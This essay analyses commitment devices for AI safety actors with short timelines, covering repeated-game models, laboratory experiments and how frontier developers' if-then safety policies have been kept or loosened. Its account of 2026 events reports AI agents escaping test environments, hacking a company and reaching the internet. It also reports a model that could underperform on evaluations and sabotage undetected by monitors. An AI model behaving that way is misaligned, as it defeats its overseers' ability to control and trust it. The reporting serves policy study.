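# Commitment devices that keep AI safety actors trustworthy when they expect little time

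## What a commitment device is, and why a short horizon calls for one

A commitment device is an arrangement that people make now so that they will be unable to break their word later, or will lose something if they do. In Greek myth, for example, Odysseus has himself tied to the mast of his ship so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. Everyday examples include a borrower pledging a house to the bank and a company signing a contract that a court will enforce.

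In AI safety, the promises come from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and from the directors, employees, outside evaluators, campaigners and officials around them. A developer promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop training if the tests go badly. An evaluator promises to publish what it finds. Safety policies, joint pledges, independent boards, outside audits, whistleblower protections and disclosure laws exist partly to make such promises believable.

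An AI safety actor is trustworthy if it keeps its word even when it would benefit from breaking it, and if others have good reason to expect this in advance. Defection means breaking a promise or a shared rule because of the benefit at that moment. Commitment devices do little to prevent promises from failing through accident or incompetence, which is a different problem.

AI safety is an unusual case because many people in the field have a short horizon. They believe the decisive events in AI will come within a few years, leaving little time to benefit from being trusted. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on forecasting AI, takes the decisive point to be when AI changes civilisation, for instance when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Plans that produce benefits only after that point will probably be heavily disrupted. Building a good reputation is one such plan,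 since it means keeping promises that have become inconvenient so that others will trust you later. Someone who doesn't expect to benefit from that trust has lost the ordinary selfish reason to be honest. They may also have gained an unselfish reason to be dishonest, if breaking a promise seems a minor wrong compared with the catastrophe it could avert.

### Binding oneself

The theory of commitment owes much to the economist Schelling (1956), who observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000 but cannot persuade the seller that this is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the house sells to the buyer for more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000,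 which is more than the house is worth, so $16,000 has become the buyer's actual limit.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't reach the third party, since otherwise the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. The terms must also be precise. Schelling warned that a threat with vague limits loses its force, because everyone can foresee that, when the moment comes, both sides will prefer to agree that nobody crossed the line.

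A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and Schelling thought people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. His example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would struggle to borrow money. He added that people often can't observe what they care about, so they have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, as when an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. A developer's promise to "take safety seriously" is similarly hard to check, whereas outsiders can see whether the developer publishes a named test before each release.

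Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways state leaders back their promises. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later if the promised action does not follow, typically through public anger at home. A leader sinks costs by spending at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling. Sunk costs show onlookers how much the leader cared at the time, but they do not reduce the later temptation to break the promise, because the money is gone either way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI, treating public commitments to test models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sinking costs.

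In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but having that option also raises the risk of war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states mostly refuse to accept the risk that comes with such rigidity. Reiter says that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a signatory stay out of a war without violating the treaty. He limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where the wrong commitment can be ruinous, and expects actors elsewhere to weigh credibility against flexibility. But a developer that thinks losing an AI race would be ruinous is in much the same position as Reiter's states, so we should expect it to write an escape clause into its promises. Such a clause lets the developer set a commitment aside in stated circumstances, such as a competitor racing ahead.

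### When keeping one's word pays

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study the value of a reputation. For example, two developers might promise each other to run slow safety tests before every release. In each round, say a year, each can keep the promise (cooperate) or quietly skip the tests (defect). If both cooperate, each receives a reward R = 3. If both defect, each receives P = 1. If only one defects, it gets the temptation payoff T = 5, and the other gets less than 1, say 0.

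In a single round, each developer does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting gives a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both developers therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the sums because each side can punish the other later. Take the harshest rule, under which one defection ends cooperation for good. Let δ, the continuation weight, stand for how much the next round counts against the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that always keeps its word receives 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). One that defects today receives 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping one's word pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and a little algebra turns that condition into

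δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

The defector gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every round that follows. If each round counts for at least half as much as the one before, the losses add up to at least as much as the gain.

A short horizon lowers δ, which is the product of two factors. The first is ordinary impatience. Suppose a payoff next year counts for 0.95 of the same payoff today. The second is the chance that the relationship lasts another year. If it has a 10% yearly chance of ending, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and honesty is clearly the better strategy. If that chance is 50%, δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and honesty is no longer the better strategy. The switch happens at a yearly chance of about 47%. The relationship could end through extinction, but it would also end if one developer became so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

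The threshold rises with the stakes. If being first to a powerful system raises T from 5 to 9, the required δ rises to 0.75. Formal models of an AI race add sanctions for this reason. Competition and a short horizon both make the threshold harder to meet, because competition raises the required δ and a short horizon lowers the actors' δ.

### Why the penalty has to come quickly

A commitment device can fill the gap. Let the developer post a bond B, which it loses the moment it defects. The bond might be money, a licence or a job. It has to cover whatever part of the temptation the future no longer covers:

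B ≥ (T−R) − δ(R−P)/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.475, the bond needed is 0.19, a small fraction of one round's payoff. The bond rises to 1.5 at δ = 0.2, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 79% that the relationship ends. A bond of 2, the full one-time gain from cheating, would be enough to make even someone who cares nothing for the future keep the promise.

If an investigation or court case delays the penalty until two rounds after the breach, it counts only δ² as much as a penalty imposed immediately. At δ = 0.2, δ² is 0.04, so the penalty must be 37.5, which is 25 times as large as an immediate penalty would need to be.

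| Yearly chance the relationship ends | δ | Bond needed if the loss is immediate | Bond needed if the loss comes two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.855 | none | none |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 79% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

Nearly all of this increase in the penalty comes from the chance that nobody will be left to collect it. Impatience explains little, since a discount factor of 0.95 a year would raise the penalty by only about a tenth over two years. Penalties that large also run into a practical limit, which Schelling noticed in the case of a contractor with no assets, because a threat to take more than somebody owns cannot be carried out. For people with short horizons, then, a device has to act fast or prevent the breach outright. Schelling's example of prevention is a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent cannot pay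 more, so there is no penalty to weigh. The AI equivalent would be a release that cannot go ahead without an outsider's signature.

Schelling also found another way out, which is to divide a deal into small steps. Two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, provided the other does, may both hold back for fear of paying alone. If they split the gift into many small instalments, neither ever risks more than one of them, and the one-off deal becomes a repeated one. Shorter steps also help in the example above. A δ of 0.475 a year is about 0.94 a month, so two developers who check on each other monthly can sustain a promise that would collapse under yearly checks. This works only if a breach can be detected within the month and the gain from cheating is no bigger than a month's worth. Routine testing might meet these conditions, but publishing a dangerous model's weights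 can't be split into instalments or undone.

### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions on students playing for real money. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports an experiment with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played anonymously on computers and never faced the same partner in more than one match. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the pair kept playing, with a chance of zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, players knew beforehand that the game would last one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the dice games.

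After a few matches to learn, players cooperated about 9% of the time when no further round was possible, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 38% when it was three quarters. How the game ended also mattered, not just its expected length. In games that lasted four rounds on average, 46% of players cooperated in the first round when a die roll determined the end, compared with 35% when the end was fixed. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35% and 11%, respectively.

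Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula (T−R)/(T−P) gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. When the continuation chance was one half, which falls between them, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second, a large difference for a modest change in payoffs. The theory did less well when the chance was three quarters, well above both thresholds, because most choices were still defections. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had each subject play between 23 and 77 such games, and found that cooperation fades to low levels with experience wherever the payoffs and the continuation chance cannot support it. They concluded that lasting cooperation requires a long enough expected future, though neither experiment suggests that such a future guarantees cooperation.

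Cooperation is hardest to sustain when the end is fixed and known. In theory it should never start, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University. In the new experiment, students played 20 to 30 games of four or eight rounds each, with a new random partner for each game. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 points a round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 87 points and left the cooperator with 5 in the "difficult" version, compared with 63 and 22 in the "easy" version.

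The table gives cooperation rates from the second half of the sessions. Opening with cooperation makes sense only if a player thinks the partner is likely enough to cooperate until somebody defects. The table also gives this minimum probability, calculated with the researchers' formula.

| Game | Belief needed | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
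| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

People cooperate even when they know when a game will end, often at high rates, and then stop as the end approaches. With practice, the players settled on cooperating up to a chosen round and defecting from then on. They slowly learned that the best reply to a partner who will defect in round eight is to defect in round seven. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games. This shift was slow enough that some cooperation survived in the early rounds when Embrey and colleagues simulated a thousand games.

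The experiments used small stakes and anonymous students who had made no promises, but the difference between games whose end depended on a die roll and games of fixed length still bears on AI. People who think the decisive moment could come in any year are playing something like the dice game. A community that converges on one expected date is closer to the fixed-length game, and its members should expect trust to break down some time before that date.

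### Three objections to the pessimistic model

Few people are certain about their horizon, and even a small chance of a long one can make keeping one's word worthwhile. Suppose someone believes that the yearly chance of an ending is probably 79% (the fast world) but might be only 10% (the slow world). All future rounds together count for about 5.9 times the present one in the slow world and 0.25 times in the fast world. With the payoffs used above, keeping one's word is the better choice once the average of these two values, weighted by credence, exceeds 1, which takes a credence of about 13% in the slow world. On this view, the calculation above is far too pessimistic, because hardly anyone in AI safety gives the slow world less than that.

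People do not always plan by their average belief. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *Broad Timelines*, urges most people to focus on short timelines, partly because their efforts have more leverage there: fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, and less will have changed before it comes. This may be good advice for choosing research, but someone who also applies it to promises will leave the 13% out of the calculation and act as if the slow world did not exist.

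A second objection is that cooperation is worth more in a crisis, when a government may have to decide within days whether to believe a company's warning, and rival developers may have to halt together on one another's word. If R rises from 3 to 4 in the model, the required δ drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and a yearly 50% chance of an ending no longer destroys the incentive. The laboratory results are consistent with this. The easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game produced similar opening cooperation, so better payoffs made up for having half as many rounds. But a crisis can also raise the temptation to defect. If T rises from 5 to 9 while R rises from 3 to 4, the required δ becomes 0.625, above the original 0.5. A promiser cannot know beforehand whether R or T will grow faster, because that depends on the crisis.

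Finally, many people treat honesty as a duty rather than an investment, and would be ashamed to consult δ before keeping a promise. The model can include them by treating shame as an immediate penalty. This makes conscience about the best commitment device available under a short horizon, where shame worth 1.5 deters as much as a later fine worth 37.5.

Conscience is a weak commitment device because outsiders cannot see it. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people regard the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Those people can commit themselves, but only as long as everybody knows who they are. Laboratory experiments also give little reason to rely on conscience. Embrey and colleagues found no subjects who cooperated regardless of what the other player did, and they cite two experiments, designed to separate fairness from calculation, in which calculation explained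 most of the cooperation. Since those games involved no promises, they probably understate how much giving one's word influences behavior. A company also has no conscience apart from that of its people, who come and go. Even a sincere sense of duty can lead someone to act alone and wrongly, as in the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic of several well-meaning people decides for everyone.

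### Five questions for any device

When others cannot see an actor's conscience and reputation has little time to work, trustworthiness has to depend more on outside arrangements. There is some evidence that these can help. In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that some forms of monitoring and punishment, but not all, significantly raised cooperation among anonymous players. Whether a particular arrangement helps depends on details that can be examined with five questions.

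1. **What triggers it?** A promise to pause "if risks become unacceptable" leaves the promiser to judge when that has happened. A score on a named test leaves less to argue about.
2. **Who can see a breach?** If only the promiser's own staff can tell, then every penalty that depends on outsiders is idle until one of them talks.
3. **What does the breaker lose?** The loss has to exceed whatever part of the temptation the future does not already cover, and it has to fall on whoever makes the decision. A fine that shareholders pay may not trouble an executive who expects the company to transform the world before the next annual report.
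4. **How soon?** At δ = 0.2 a delay of two rounds multiplies the necessary penalty by 25. A device that blocks the act beforehand escapes the problem.
5. **Who can cancel it?** Schelling's house buyer was bound only as long as the third party refused to let go. A commitment that the promiser can rewrite alone, at any time, binds for as long as the promiser wishes.

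## If-then safety policies and what they have made companies do

Frontier developers make many of their safety promises in policies they write and publish themselves. These policies usually center on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies.

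Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then policies in 2023, explained their appeal in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is imminent can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. Those who expect it soon can hope for safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or not at all commit themselves to little more than running tests. A developer can also make the promise early, before there is any temptation to break it. But promising is easy at that stage, even for a developer that doesn't mean it.

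### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's worked example starts from the threat that an AI model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. He derives a capability threshold from this threat, which he calls a tripwire. A model crosses the tripwire if it can guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

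The developer then needs a test. The most direct test would be to give capable novices some money, basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers look for substitutes. They might set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless pathogen. Or they might have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service, note where the novices need most help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The cheapest tests, also the most common in 2024, ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

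Answering test questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly on a simple question-and-answer test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. Even a bad result can mislead if the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Karnofsky proposes a buffer that requires safeguards when tests suggest the model is getting close to the threshold, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

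The "then" half of the example requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Either safeguard alone would achieve little, because users can "jailbreak" a model by wording requests to get around its training to refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can remove that training altogether. To check the first safeguard, a red team (people whose job is to attack it) tries to extract the forbidden advice, and the developer treats the protection as sufficient only if the team fails.

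A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear. The pause is the expensive part of the promise, so it is the part a developer has most reason to escape.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A regulator could fill that role in Karnofsky's example, but under the companies' own policies the company decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision.

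### What holds a company to its own policy

OpenAI's framework depends heavily on the company's goodwill when judged by the five questions about commitment devices. The trigger is a named capability, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached it by weighing all the available evidence, and no test score is decisive. Outsiders see only the results that the company publishes, which it may summarise or redact. Employees are better placed, since they can request a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

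A company that breaches its if-then safety policy mainly risks embarrassment, the penalty that early advocates of such policies had in mind. The embarrassment can come within days if the breach is public, but may never come otherwise. Some laws now require developers to publish safety policies, but OpenAI (2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond those duties. OpenAI can cancel a commitment by amending the framework through its ordinary decision-making process, which ends with the chief executive.

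A pause prevents the dangerous act outright, which should suit people who expect little time. But at a frontier developer, the person the limit is meant to stop can usually change it, unlike Schelling's buying agent, whose limit was set by someone else.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Despite these weaknesses, the policies have changed what companies do. Anthropic's RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In May 2025 the company activated the third level, ASL-3, after concluding that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company would have had no reason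 to act if it had waited for proof, so the episode supports the use of a buffer.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main job. He believes the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses that most concerned it, without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. The policy also helped coordinate people with other priorities. Engineers had to fit the filters into live products, and colleagues had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. Anthropic also published a report explaining how it met the standard. When employees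 propose loosening a filter, somebody often points out that the company will have to explain the change in the next update.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky welcomes the growth in security work but worries that the focus on weights drew attention from many duller improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, in which case the company could probably have met it without the new data limits.

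This testimony comes from someone who promoted the original policy and later led its rewriting, and no outsider can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Karnofsky also thinks most of the benefit came from having a publicly declared goal, and that the threat of a pause mattered much less. He may be right, but the belief also suited him because he wanted to remove the threat.

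### Did OpenAI's policy require its pauses?

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The Preparedness Framework explains only part of this.

| What OpenAI stopped | Timing | What prompted it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Its models' attack on Hugging Face | No |
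| Work on the Astra model that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Yes, and arguably it required more |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Unclear |
| Training and evaluation of its strongest models | From about 25 September | An agent's escape onto the internet | No, only a review of safeguards |

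The first pause lasted two weeks and concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to this incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause specifically to the incident. The framework ties pauses to capabilities and does not require one after an incident, so management appears to have chosen to pause.

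Astra is a harder case. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version described safeguards only for High. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it when one did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

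On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also said the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing at that threshold. But OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls.

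Whether this kept the promise depends on how the promise is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, because the model might be Critical and OpenAI had no written Critical standard. A looser reading requires a halt only after a formal finding, and also treats the new controls as the missing standard. The framework calls for OpenAI to have "specified" the safeguards but doesn't require it to publish them first, so outsiders cannot tell when it met the condition. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model on 3 September.

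OpenAI judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient, and no outsider had to approve the release. It had strengthened them considerably, adding monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in other tests. Still, the release relied partly on a kind of monitoring that the model could sometimes defeat.

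The September pause followed an incident in a training run on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI stopped the affected run and, about five days after the escape, decided to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

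That wording suggests a choice, and OpenAI cited no threshold. The framework requires the company to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient when they appear not to be working. It arguably required more in this case, since a Critical model needs adequate safeguards throughout its development and these had just failed, but OpenAI did not make that argument. A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

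Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The pauses were costly, but they are what Fearon calls sunk costs, which do not bind the same managers or their successors next time.

### How promises have given way

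Companies can still dispute which models a precise threshold covers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a policy of not deploying models that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own. This seems right, since a coding agent that misreports what it has done can cause damage that a chatbot cannot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The exact threshold let outsiders see the problem, but none of them could make xAI withdraw the coding model.

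Google had a similar dispute in February 2026. It had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. It then upgraded Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

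OpenAI's dispute that month was over the wording of its safety framework. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company called the framework ambiguous and argued that it required the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. The text mostly supports them, because it mentions long-range autonomy in describing the risk but not as a condition in the list of required safeguards.

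OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause. Since April 2025, the clause has let OpenAI lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

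The clause rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a developer adds to what its competitors have already created. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may do less additional harm than the first. But every developer can reason this way, and the total risk may end up far above what any of them would have accepted alone. The duty to stay more careful than the rival slows this process, though it also means that the least careful competitor sets the minimum. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause. The company did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

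Broken promises of resources can be harder to notice. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend four years giving 20% of the computing power it had already secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The pledge had no public schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was falling behind. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

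In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for each area of risk, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its initial story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left as the team's head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW described it as undisputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking.

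Spreading the work out could help by putting risk assessors closer to the engineers who build the models, but it could also leave nobody with an overall view or the standing to object. Either way, the framework assigns its formal role to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive can replace. OpenAI could also reorganise the Preparedness team without breaking any written commitment.

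### Why borderline models tend to pass

When a developer tests its own models and finds that one has crossed a threshold, it bears most of the burden, because it may have to delay a release or stop training while its competitors continue. Other people get most of the benefit of an accurate finding, and it may take years before anyone can show that a finding was wrong.

Testers can bias a result without falsifying anything, because they choose which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and how to weigh conflicting evidence. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold, and five equally defensible versions of the test each have an independent 50% chance of clearing it. The chance that at least one version clears the model is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Researchers who sincerely find that version the most convincing will report that the model is safe.

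Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described enormous pressure at Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls. Both Anthropic with ASL-3 and OpenAI with Astra did reach inconvenient conclusions about their own models, but the burden of meeting the requirements was bearable in those cases. Anthropic had filters it could deploy, and OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first warning.

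The pressure was greatest over Anthropic's next capability thresholds. People generally understood the RSP to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers at those thresholds. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. For a developer with a short horizon, such a pause could last through the whole period that it expects to matter. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026.

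## How Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish an if-then safety policy, and the promise to pause was central to it. The original RSP (Anthropic, 2023) stated in bold that the company would pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026, before any model had required it to pause.

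### The promise and its escape clauses

Under the 2023 procedure, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. Each test was meant to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase away from having those abilities. Because that margin was larger than the gap between tests, a model that narrowly passed one test would face the next before it could become dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model already had dangerous abilities, executives would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

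Anthropic ruled out in advance the defence that its models added little to the risk rivals' models already posed. It measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, and wrote that the dangers of rivals' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It warned that reasoning otherwise could lead to a "race to the bottom".

The escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its commitment in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary amendments needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. Anthropic had to publish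 amendments before putting them into practice, and expected most to be incremental.

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), restated the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk "below acceptable levels". A footnote widened the escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk, an argument it had rejected a year earlier. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. But the clause no longer required a rogue state,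 an imminent catastrophe or consultation with governments.

Several smaller revisions also loosened the policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time, and some were good. For example, the excluded insiders were few, and the main threat came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. Still, the log shows that Anthropic tended to change requirements when it was close to having to meet them.

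### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) called it a voluntary framework when announcing version 3.0.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developers lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

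| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training, or withhold the model, if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise. Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Models that help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic will keep safeguards at least this strong, whatever others do |
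| Models that help experts make new and far deadlier weapons | A higher standard, never fully defined | Anthropic will extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses. Security against state-backed thieves is a recommendation to the industry |
| Models that automate AI research | An argued case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models, and stronger security | Anthropic will pursue its own published goals. A "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
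| Reporting | Reports on the capabilities and safeguards of particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Going ahead because rivals are dangerous anyway | The board may lower safeguards after consulting the Trust | The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report |
| Amending the policy | The board approves, after consulting the Trust | The same |

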